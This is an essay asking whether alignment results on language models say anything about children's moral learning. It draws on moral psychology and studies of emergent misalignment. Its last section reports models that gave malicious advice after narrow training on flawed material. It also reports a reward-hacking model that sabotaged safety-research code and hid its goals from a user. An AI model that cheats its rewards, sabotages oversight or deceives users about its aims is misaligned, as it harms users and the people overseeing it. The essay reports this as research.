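# Can results from aligning language models tell us anything about moral learning in people?

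## What is being compared?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models to serve as assistants, and alignment is the work of making the assistants behave as people intend. Moral learning is the process by which a person comes to judge, care about and act on right and wrong. Alignment researchers have found patterns in how models learn good and bad conduct, and some of these sound much like what parents and teachers have long said about children.

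Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A seven-year-old might tell small lies about whether she has brushed her teeth, or a pupil might copy his homework once a week. If one narrow bad habit can make a model behave badly in general, should parents and teachers worry more about these small lapses?

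That question is about what models can teach us about people. Reasoning from people to models is more familiar. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that anyone who hopes to align machines should look at how people raise children, since carers have always had to bring up independent beings who share their values but can also reject them. Gopnik treats the child as the better-understood case. In the question about the small lapse, the model has that role. There is some reason to start from the model, since a researcher can train the same model twice and change one thing, which nobody can do with a child.

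### How a language model gets its conduct

Several stages of training shape an assistant's conduct, and we can follow a single message through all of them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the example of a message from a user who has to give a presentation the next day and is panicking.

**Pretraining.** The model begins as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. The training program runs through an enormous amount of human writing and has the model predict each next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. After each prediction, it adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of answering anyone. In one of Lambert's examples, a base model asked for the capital of France may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy,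 as if filling out a quiz. Given the panicking presenter's message, it might add two more sentences of panic or produce a web forum's worth of replies, some kind and some mocking.

Prediction of this sort takes more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which a man must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. To continue the story well, a model needs at least a rough idea of what each character wants and believes. Marks and colleagues use the word persona for a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way. A base model has many personas, both good and bad, before any developer has tried to train it to behave well.

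**Fine-tuning on examples.** Developers next collect conversations in which an assistant replies well. For the presenter, the example might be a calm answer that suggests one practice run and an early night. The model is trained to predict the text as before, but only the words of the reply count. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, was trained on roughly 10,000 such examples. After this stage the model answers questions, but it has only been trained to copy good replies. Each example makes one good reply more likely without showing what a worse one would look like.

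Comparisons between replies supply information that the examples leave out. Lambert compares two replies to the presenter. The blunt one tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests a quick run-through of the main points, and then gives permission to rest. Human raters choose between replies like these for thousands of messages (about 33,000 for InstructGPT), and developers train a separate model, the reward model, to give any reply a single score that fits the raters' choices. The usual formula converts the difference between two scores, *d*, into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply: 1/(1 + e^−d). The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when they differ by 2. The score reflects what raters liked when they read the replies, and nothing in the procedure checks how the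 presentation went.

**Reinforcement learning.** The assistant now writes fresh replies to the presenter, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Because the score is at best a proxy for what people want, pushing it too far spoils the result. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, so that the quantity to be maximised is

average score − β × (distance from the model as it stood before this stage).

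A large β holds the model near its starting point; a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

Since InstructGPT, developers have also started using rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a sum is right, but no such check exists for comforting a nervous speaker. They also write down the traits and principles they want a model to have, and *Open Character Training* (2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI train towards these written statements. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes all these later stages as teaching the base model to play one particular character, the helpful and honest "AI Assistant".

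Researchers disagree about how much the later stages add, and this matters for any comparison with upbringing. Lambert describes a view that these stages mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Marks and colleagues hold a similar view about character. They think the later stages select and refine a persona from those the model already has, although they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are right, correcting a model is more like choosing among existing characters than forming a new one. Lambert thinks the view he describes fits light training better than the heavy training now common at the leading companies. DeepSeek's R1 model used only about 5 per cent as much computing time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but he expects that share to keep growing.

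### What moral learning covers

There is no such recipe for a child's moral learning. In *Moral Development*, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) take morality to include concerns with other people's welfare, rights and fair treatment, and the judgements, reasoning, emotions and actions that express those concerns. Much of this appears early. Around their first birthday, children both help and hit other people more and more often. By their third birthday, many protest when a puppet destroys another puppet's property, and show guilt over what they have done themselves.

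It helps to distinguish judgement, motivation and conduct. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, mention a child who pushes a friend out of the sandbox, sees that the friend is upset, and learns not to do it again. After that, she may judge that pushing is wrong, and say so if asked. She may care about not doing it, so that the thought of upsetting her friend stops her. Or she may simply push less. Psychologists call it internalisation when a value that other people first upheld comes to guide her even when nobody is watching, so good behaviour in front of a teacher is poor evidence of it.

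These parts do not always go together. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, warn that the processes behind a person's own moral behaviour differ from those behind judgements of other people's, so findings about one may not hold for the other. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* notes that people who can reason well about right and wrong often fail to act on it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sincere moral judgement by itself gives a person any motivation to act. According to the work that Malle and Robbins summarise, studies of psychopaths and of people with acquired sociopathy have not settled the question.

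Judgement, conduct and caring should also be distinguished in models. A model's sound answer to a question about ethics is evidence about something like judgement, and the code it writes when a user asks for help is evidence about conduct. Neither shows whether the model has anything that corresponds to caring.

Psychologists have studied several sources of children's morals, and most of them can be found in the sandbox. Feedback is an obvious one. Dahl and Srinivasan note that families respond with strong encouragement when a toddler helps and disapproval when a toddler hits. Feedback need not be deliberate. In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) points out that an adult's involuntary look of displeasure can work as a punishment, so that a norm "leaks" from one person to another without any teaching. Instruction is deliberate, as when a parent states the rule or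 explains how pushing affected the friend.

A child may also imitate an older brother who waits his turn. Heyes cautions that copying can pass on an act without its meaning. For example, a child might learn to bow to elders by watching people who bow only out of habit.

Emotion plays a part when the friend's tears upset the child who pushed. This response may be partly learned. Heyes cites an experiment in which adults saw smiles while grimacing and grimaces while smiling. After just 16 such occasions, they tended to respond to a smile with a grimace. The two children may also argue about whose turn it was, and according to *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change*, reasoning about such disagreements drives changes in moral judgement from childhood to adulthood. As a peer, the friend has none of a parent's authority but can bargain, push back or go and play elsewhere. Maier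 and colleagues would add that children can learn from the consequences of their actions even when nobody praises, scolds or sets an example.

Psychologists disagree about how much weight to give reasoning and intuition. Reasoning is central in much of the research on children and adolescents, but leading researchers who study infants or adults consider it peripheral and give priority to quick, emotional intuition. Dahl and Srinivasan consider the dispute unresolved.

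The main theories differ partly over how children get beyond obedience. Jean Piaget interviewed children and concluded that the young ones look to what authorities command and older ones judge by their own principles, according to Lumen Learning's *Moral Development*. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* describes how Lawrence Kohlberg extended this idea into a series of stages from childhood into adulthood. Elliot Turiel challenged the claim that young children confuse morality with convention. Children of three or four typically say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults allowed it, which mere deference does not easily explain.

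A newer approach is to study how the learning works, step by step. *Moral Learning* (Cushman, Kumar and Railton, 2017) surveys research that borrows formal methods from other fields, including reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference, a rule for revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence. In the reinforcement-learning version, a person becomes more or less likely to repeat an act depending on whether it turned out better or worse than expected. Maier and colleagues propose that people also learn in this way which methods of deciding to use, such as following rules or weighing costs and benefits, so a lesson from one case can carry over to quite different ones.

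Gopnik notes that reinforcement learning in machines grew from an old idea in psychology. Psychologists who study moral learning have since adopted the engineers' mathematics. Some of the similarity between the two fields therefore comes from this shared history, and their common use of terms like "reward" and "error" is not a discovery about children.

### Three findings, and three things they might mean

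Three findings about models come up again and again in this comparison.

*Value generalisation* is the spread of a value or trait from cases covered in training to cases that were not. Betley and colleagues found and named its harmful form, emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many kinds of bad behaviour.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is untrue or bad advice. A sycophantic assistant would assure the panicking presenter that muddled slides were excellent.

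*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend. For instance, if a reward model happens to favour long replies, an assistant can raise its score by padding its replies.

Someone who compares results from aligning language models with children's behaviour could be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

One claim is that **models behave like people**. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic find the company's assistants "shockingly human-like", down to signs of frustration over a hard task. Because this claim is only about behavior, it could be true even if models learned that behavior in a way no child ever has, much as an actor can convincingly portray grief without being bereaved.

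A bolder claim is that **models learn like people**, meaning that similar experience changes both in similar ways and for similar reasons. Similar behaviour doesn't establish this. Marks and colleagues accept that models and people behave alike, but still describe the training of language models as "quite unlike" human learning. The parent's worry about the toothbrush depends mostly on the claim that models learn like people, because she can learn little about whether small lies made an adult dishonest from the fact that a finished model resembles that adult.

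The most modest claim is that **models suggest ideas worth testing on people**. It requires hardly any likeness between models and people, since a good hypothesis can come from anywhere. A psychologist who had read about emergent misalignment might follow a group of children to see whether those who get away with fibs at bedtime later cheat more at games. All the evidence would then come from the children. Until someone does the study, this claim alone gives the parent a reason to be curious about the small lapse, but not to treat it more severely. A result about a model could justify more than curiosity only if it were itself evidence about people.

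## On what grounds could a result about a model count as evidence about people?

A parent who has read about the insecure-code experiment could draw conclusions from it about her daughter's small lies in four ways, some of which need far more support than others.

The least demanding is to use the experiment as a source of hypotheses, which requires only that somebody can test them on children.

A model can also show that a moral distinction can be learned. If a learner with no built-in moral knowledge picks up the distinction from examples, the distinction doesn't have to be innate. This bears on children only if the model had no richer examples than a child gets, had no hidden advantage, and learned the distinction that people actually draw. Even then, the result shows only that children could learn the distinction from such examples, and they may acquire it some other way.

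The parent might go further and suppose that her daughter and the model face the same problem and have found the same solution. Any learner that gets away with one lie has to work out whether lying works only in that situation or more widely. If the evidence favors the broader conclusion, a good learner of any kind will tend to reach it. This reasoning requires that both face the same problem and that the problem has few good solutions. If there are many, two learners can easily settle on different ones.

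The inference that requires the most evidence is that the model and the child share a mechanism. This would mean that the same internal steps lead the model to apply a lesson about code to conversation and the child to apply a lesson about toothbrushes to exams. To show this, researchers would have to know the steps in both learners, ideally by interfering with one step and watching what changes. They can do this in a model but not in a child.

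The claim that models learn like people could mean that both reach the same solution or that both learn by the same mechanism. An objection that refutes one reading may not refute the other.

### The same problem, or only the same answers?

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a scheme that helps to distinguish these claims. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recall one of his examples, a cash register, in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. At the computational level, we ask what problem the register solves and what the ideal solution is. It adds prices, and addition suits the job because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the shopper unloads the basket. At the algorithmic level, we ask what steps it follows. It might add column by column and carry, or convert every price to binary first. At the implementation level, we ask what physical parts carry out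 those steps, such as cogs or chips. Two registers can be alike at the computational level and differ at the other two.

The same goes for the child in the sandbox. At the computational level, she has to work out from other people's reactions what they forbid. She could keep something like a running score for each kind of act, or guess at the rule and drop the guesses that fail. These are different algorithms, and neurons could presumably implement either.

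Most people who defend models as evidence about the mind claim a likeness only at the computational level. They do so partly out of caution, because a brain and a language model have such different parts, and partly because a model is easiest to understand at that level. Ku and colleagues point out that engineers write a model's training objective themselves but have to discover its algorithms afterwards, much as psychologists do with people.

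Ku and colleagues take the familiar approach of using psychologists' methods to understand models, but one of their examples shows a risk in using models to understand people. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and only 17 per cent of the time if the answer was 29. The two counting tasks are nearly identical, but GPT-4 was trained to predict text, and 30 appears in text more often than 29. An observer who saw only the lists of 30 would have concluded that the model and a careful person were solving the same problem.

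In other results, models behave more like people. GPT-4's probability judgements break the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. Models are also more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, which is a well-known human error. Shared errors are usually better evidence of a shared process than shared successes, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. But they are weaker evidence than usual in the case of language models, which learned from text written by people who make the same errors.

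A language model is explicitly trained first to predict the next piece of text, then to raise a score that stands in for human approval. No one has written down an objective for a toddler, who may want a toy, a friend and a happy mother all at once. Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, suggest that psychologists have concentrated on collecting effects and may have lost sight of the capacities they set out to explain. They discuss extending Marr's levels of analysis to developmental and social psychology, and moral learning would be a good candidate. Until someone states the child's problem precisely enough to compare it with a training objective, the inference that children and models share a solution lacks its main premise, which is that they face the same problem.

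Linguists have already debated whether language models can provide evidence about people. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics of their 2025 article on what linguists can learn from language models. One critic, Resnik, imagines aliens who have learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their mechanisms to match ours. Sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that if dolphin scientists were given a shark with an easily probed brain, they would learn a great deal from it.

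They surely would. They would learn what hunting requires of any animal and which of their assumptions held only for dolphins, but they would still have to study dolphins to discover echolocation.

Futrell and Mahowald also hope, more ambitiously, that very different systems converge on similar mechanisms when a task is so hard that there are few ways to do it. They cite parallels between artificial networks and the visual system. Resnik doubts that this carries over to language, because he thinks language breaks up into distinct subproblems that a system could solve in different ways. His doubt is stronger for morality, since even one person can judge that something is wrong without caring about it or acting on that judgment.

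### Could a child learn it from the evidence?

The learnability argument requires less, and it bears on an old dispute about what children are born with. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) hold that all humans have a moral faculty, and they base their framework on Noam Chomsky's view of language. Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to learn grammar from scratch, so some of it must be innate. By analogy, people would have a "universal moral grammar". As Rottman and Young (2015) describe it, this theory allows for differences between cultures because each child's surroundings adjust the innate principles.

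In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998), Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke wanted to explain puzzling moral intuitions. For example, many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. In three experiments, 125 people judged whether various actions were permissible. Participants largely agreed in their judgements but gave widely differing reasons for them, and they consistently failed to state the principles that fitted those judgements. Mikhail and colleagues concluded that adults can't be teaching these principles explicitly, since adults don't know what the principles are. They proposed that the principles develop from an innate faculty.

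The general form of the argument is called the poverty of the stimulus. *Origins of Moral Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, lays it out in steps. Children acquire some piece of knowledge that they could learn from data only if they had a particular kind of evidence. They never get that evidence, so they don't learn it from data. All acquisition is either data-driven or innately primed, so this knowledge must be innately primed.

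The argument depends mostly on its premises about evidence, which are hard to establish. Pullum and Scholz, quoted in the notes, reviewed the linguistic cases in 2002 and did not find "a single good supporting example"; the notes' author knows of only one since. The moral version has the further weakness that participants in the 1998 experiments were between 18 and 60, so the results don't show what a young child knows or has heard by that age. And a principle that nobody can state may still be learnable from examples. Few people could say how far from a stranger they stand in a queue, yet the distance varies from country to country and children learn it.

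The psychologist Kiley Hamlin argues from experiments with infants that some moral evaluation appears too early for socialisation to explain it. If she is right, the innate contribution includes a preference for helpers over hinderers, though that preference is less fine-grained than the distinctions in the trolley cases.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) replies directly to the moral grammarians. It argues that children can learn the distinctions they draw by ordinary statistical inference from the examples they hear. The central idea is the size principle, which researchers had already used to study how children learn the meanings of words.

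*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains this with dice. A friend owns five dice, with six, seven, eight, nine and ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it twelve times out of sight, and reports a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be quite a coincidence if a ten-sided die never landed on a higher number. A die with *n* sides produces any particular run of twelve numbers with probability (1/*n*)^12. The six-sided die is therefore (10/6)^12, or about 460, times as likely to have produced the run as the ten-sided one, and (7/6)^12, or about six, times as likely as the seven-sided one. Since each die had the same chance of being picked, the probability that she rolled the six-sided one is about 83 per cent.

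Moral rules can be nested in the same way. Suppose a child works out that there is a rule about broken promises. The rule might be "don't break your promises", or it might be "see to it that promises don't get broken", which would also forbid her from standing by while her brother breaks his. Everything that violates the narrow rule also violates the wide one, just as every number on the six-sided die is also on the ten-sided one.

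Now suppose that adults only ever scold children for breaking their own promises. If the wide rule were in force, some of the scoldings, say half, should have been for standing by. Each scolding for a broken promise is then twice as probable under the narrow rule as under the wide one. A child who began with no preference should favour the narrow rule by 2 to 1 after one example, 32 to 1 after five and about 1,000 to 1 after ten, without anyone telling her that allowing is different from doing.

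According to May, everyday experience and a corpus of recorded conversations with children both suggest that adults mostly tell children what to do or not to do themselves. Nichols extends the idea to the difference between harms a person intends and harms she merely foresees. For example, she might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make him cry. If children hear only about intended harms, it is again more reasonable for them to infer the narrow rule, which forbids only those harms. In his book *Rational rules*, Nichols gives similar accounts of other features of moral systems, including the assumption that an act is allowed unless a rule forbids it.

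After a single example of a violation, participants in these experiments took a new rule to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. With the numbers above, one example should move them no further than 2 to 1, which suggests that they arrived with a leaning towards narrow rules. The leaning could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have learned it. Most of the rules people have met were about what one does, so they expect the next one to be too. Ayars and Nichols call this an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules in general are like. Both explanations fit the result, since anyone who can take part in such an experiment has already learned many rules.

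May likes the account but thinks it is incomplete. Many wrongs in ordinary life are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory must also explain how people learn wide rules, which cover omissions as well as actions. Parents who say "don't lie" also seldom list the exceptions, and May suspects that children learn about white lies partly by noticing that nobody gets punished for them.

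A nativist could also reply that the size principle helps a learner choose between a narrow and a wide rule only if the learner can already tell doing from allowing and thinks the difference might matter. Perhaps that starting point is innate. This reply would save moral nativism by making it much more modest, since the ability to tell who caused what is useful for many things besides morality.

### What a model could add

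Current language models draw these distinctions fluently. They can generate an explanation of why diverting the trolley seems better than pushing the man, and can often cite the philosophers who disagree. Does this show that children could learn the distinction from experience?

A model that learns moral judgement from text doesn't refute the moral grammarians, because they claimed that a child's evidence is poor, and the model's evidence is rich enough to include moral philosophy. The parallel debate about grammar gives a sense of the difference in scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites an estimate that children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year. At the top of that range, a ten-year-old would have heard about 70 million words. Recent large models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words,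 so they receive roughly 100,000 times as much. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, gives this as a reason that such models are useless for linguistics, since a child's language grows from very little input.

The objection about the amount of training data is strong against today's largest models, but researchers can train smaller models on less. The BabyLM challenge limits entrants to 10 or 100 million tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the results as interesting but preliminary, and encouraging to both sides. In another study, researchers trained a network on about a year and a half of recordings from a camera on one child's head. The network learned to match words to new pictures about as well as a well-known system trained on far more data.

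Warstadt and Bowman, whose analysis the Encyclopedia follows, recommend ablation experiments. The researcher removes from the training text the evidence that nativists say is necessary for learning a construction but missing from children's experience, then checks whether the model learns the construction anyway. If it does, that evidence was not necessary. This method would suit the dispute about moral rules well. A researcher could train a small model on about as much text as a child encounters, in which adults correct children only for what they do, with every discussion of standing by removed. She could then introduce a new rule and see how far the model extends it. She could also train one model on rules about acts and another on rules about outcomes, then give each a single example of a new rule. That would test whether a learner can acquire the overhypothesis that Ayars and Nichols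 propose.

A success in such an experiment would still need interpreting. The model must not have started with a bias towards the right answer, which is hard to rule out because the usual design of a language model may unintentionally favour some patterns. It must also have learned what people know, rather than only how to reproduce their statements. A model could give the approved verdict on every trolley case by learning which verbs go with "wrong". Moral psychologists would have to test for this knowledge as linguists do, by altering a model's internal states and checking whether its answers change as they should.

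A model's failure to learn moral rules would be less informative than it seems, because the fault may lie with the model rather than its training data. May is right that if artificial systems turned out not to learn moral rules under the conditions children are in, this might count against Nichols. But Futrell and Mahowald describe a case in which one kind of network learned to form English questions by a crude rule about word order, while another, with a different training objective, learned the rule that linguists think is correct from the same data. Anyone who had looked only at the first network would have wrongly concluded that the data were too poor.

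Futrell and Mahowald also argue that the success of language models shows a learner can start with soft leanings, many of them useful for other things, rather than the strict, language-specific rules that Chomsky's followers expected. It doesn't show that children start with nothing. The same lesson carries over to morals. An infant who attends to faces and dislikes the sound of crying would have leanings of this sort, and together with what her parents say, they might be enough for her to learn morals without an innate moral grammar.

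The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, in the case of language, a tension between two uses of models. A model used to prove that something can be learned without innate help should begin with no human-like biases, but one used as a stand-in for a person should have them. The same tension affects the results that started this inquiry. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code had already absorbed an enormous amount of human writing about good and bad people, so their result doesn't show that a learner can acquire or lose morals from insecure code alone.

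### Models that predict people

Even if large models are poor proof of what a child can learn, they may be good models of how people think. The most ambitious attempt so far to build such a model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected the results of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote every experiment as plain text. A typical record contains instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by each choice and what it won. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the collection includes moral dilemmas. Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama, an existing language model, to predict the choices.

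Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. The geometric average of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices was about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. It still predicted people's choices when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, and when the task was logical reasoning, an area deliberately excluded from the training data. It was much worse at predicting an artificial player than a human one, as one would hope of a model of people.

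The main objection to Centaur predates it. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) describe an argument they find throughout the field. It holds that if a model works as people do, its output will resemble theirs, and that since its output does resemble theirs, the model works as people do. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street may be the result of a burst pipe. Similar output implies neither a similar process nor a different one.

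Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that look the same from outside and always show the same time, though one has clockwork inside and the other a microchip. You can tell the time from either, but you can't learn how one works by opening the other. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) adds another example, in which an honest student and a cheat get the same grade.

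A defender can claim that a match makes similar processes more probable, without claiming that it proves them, and Guest and Martin allow that a carefully worded "may" makes this a different argument. The strength of the evidence then depends on how likely the match would have been if the processes were different. That two strangers both misspell "accommodate" is little reason to think they went to the same school, but forty shared unusual misspellings might be. Centaur's success on held-out participants is weak evidence because Binz and colleagues trained it to match people on those tasks, and a flexible enough system would have done so however it worked inside. Its result with the magic carpets is better evidence because it had not been trained on them.

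It matters, then, whether Centaur performs tasks by understanding them. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well and changed the text. In one version they deleted the instructions. In another they replaced them with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text said. A person following that order would have pressed J throughout, but Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, and it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues in the data, and suggest that one cue could be whether a person's responses tend to stay the same or alternate.

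Liu and Ding rightly note that Centaur did better with the full text, so it was using some of the content, and they don't think the general approach is invalid. It also wouldn't be surprising if people's recent choices helped predict their next one. But a model that predicts choices this way may capture nothing about why people make them.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues also object that Binz and colleagues never tested whether Centaur reproduces many of the specific effects psychologists use to choose between theories. They point out that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. They also doubt that even a perfect imitation would explain anything. In a Radboud University interview, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest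 illustrate this last point with tide tables, since sailors had accurate ones long before anyone knew what caused the tides.

Van Rooij and Guest also argue that artificial systems can never reach human-level cognition and will at best be "decoys". The argument from the tide tables doesn't depend on this claim, because a model could equal or surpass people at everything and still explain them poorly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues defend using formal models and simulations to build theories. They object to treating a machine as a mind on the grounds that it gives the right answers.

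The defenders do, however, distinguish prediction from explanation. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a programme in which researchers first build models that can handle realistic tasks and then work out how the models do so. A small case study with Centaur shows how this might work. In an old experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. Researchers used a language model to generate a possible explanation, that people count the favourable ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. They wrote this as a formula and looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly but the formula had not. In these cases, people had chosen the product favoured by a better expert even though the other had more favourable ratings. The researchers therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the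 two strategies, and the new formula fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

Centaur didn't have to think like a person for this to work. It identified choices that needed explaining, and the evidence for the new formula was what people had chosen. None of the criticisms above rules out using a model this way, as a source of hypotheses. Guest and Martin's clock example doesn't weaken the learnability argument much either, since a proof that some evidence is sufficient needn't copy the way children use it. The example does count against inferring a shared mechanism, and so far no finding about Centaur comes close to supporting that inference.

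Guest and Martin also object that when a network matches people, its makers count this as evidence of likeness, but when it mistakes an obvious panda for a gibbon because someone has imperceptibly altered the picture, they conclude that it needs adjusting. Alignment researchers might take this objection to heart. Anyone who cites emergent misalignment as a lesson about children ought to say beforehand which results in models would count against that lesson.

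### Why the analogy may be weaker in reverse

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their colleagues were neglecting people as a rich source of evidence about alignment. Every adult is an intelligent being who came to hold values through some real learning process. If that is a good argument, models might seem to be just as good a source of evidence about people, because if a model resembles a child, the child also resembles the model.

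An engineer who looks to people for evidence about models may want to know whether any learning process can produce a being that cares about others, and a single kind person is enough to show that one can. Psychologists who look to models for evidence about people already know that children become moral, and they want to know how. A machine that learns similar conduct shows one way to learn it, but children may learn it differently.

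The engineer can also repair a poor analogy by changing the model. An essay in Asterisk describes the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's theory that evolution has equipped the brain with a "steering subsystem", a mostly fixed set of circuits that directs what the rest of the brain learns by rewarding such things as play and social bonding. The theory is far from validated in its details, as the essay notes, but an engineer who finds it plausible can build similar signals into a machine and test their effect. A psychologist comparing a child with a model that lacks these signals can't remove them from the child. She would have to argue that they don't affect what is learned, which is a lot to assume about moral learning. For example, if a girl lies about brushing her teeth and feels a pang when her mother believes her, she learns something that no model could have learned from writing insecure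 code.

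## What happens when a model is trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour?

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for code and the reply contains code with a security flaw and gives no warning. They made sure that no request mentioned security. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The reply copies the file but also changes the settings so that anyone on the computer can read or alter the copy.

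After the training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks, as expected. It was also asked eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second model scored its answers for harm. Surprisingly, about 20 per cent of the answers were harmful, whereas none had been before the training. The model told a bored user to look in the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make her woozy, and it suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. The more capable GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about half the time, while weaker models hardly ever did.

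### The same code for an innocent reason

Betley and colleagues compared this model with three others, including one trained on secure code for the same tasks. That model didn't become malicious, so neither the extra training nor the coding explains the malice. Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but didn't show the same broad malice towards people who had asked for nothing harmful. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, but it gave vicious advice to someone who was bored.

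The last model learned from the same insecure code, but this time the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. This model didn't become broadly malicious either.

This comparison matters most for any lesson about people, because it keeps the act the same and changes only the reason for it. If writing bad code were a habit that spread through practice, both models should have gone wrong, since both had practised equally. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention makes the difference. So even if the finding applied fully to children, it wouldn't mean that saying false things leads to worse behaviour. A girl who bluffs in a card game says false things too, but only her lie about the toothbrush would be a worry, because it suggests she is willing to deceive her parents.

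A later experiment weakens the result somewhat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on the code with innocent reasons, then adding cues from the training to the test questions, such as a remark that the task was for educational purposes. With these cues, the model gave malicious answers at a significant rate. The innocent reason had limited the bad behaviour to certain settings but had not prevented it altogether.

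### Which bad lessons spread?

Training on wrong advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions for each. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misbehaviour, while correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurd ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

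Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a model called o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too began to misbehave broadly. In the other experiments, the wrong answers came from a model that had been told to get things wrong, so traces of those instructions in the answers might have caused the broad misbehaviour. The reinforcement learning result makes this explanation less likely, because a reward is only a number and can carry far less information.

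Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, used no training. They placed 16 examples of bad advice on one subject before a question about another. Across 11 models, the share of harmful answers ranged from almost none to about a fifth. The examples didn't have to be harmful. After 16 common misconceptions, such as the belief that you can curse people if you know their true name, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 24 per cent of the time, and it gave some after only two. Nothing inside the model changes, and the effect disappears when the examples are removed, so this is hardly the kind of learning that concerns a parent. But it suggests that a few false statements are enough for a model to predict how the rest of a conversation will go.

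Cheating is closer to the misconduct that worries schools. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, had a model learn to cheat on coding tasks in a realistic training setting. Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiment, told Qureshi (2026) that the misconduct spread well beyond cheating. When the researchers had the model help with real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it only wanted reward, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. Wang and colleagues got a milder result from a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It deceived people and sabotaged oversight more, but it didn't become malicious in general.

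Most of these experiments train models on examples that are more uniformly bad than what anyone encounters in life. When Wang and colleagues trained models on wrong answers written by people, the models became broadly malicious only if they had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

### What sort of character would do this?

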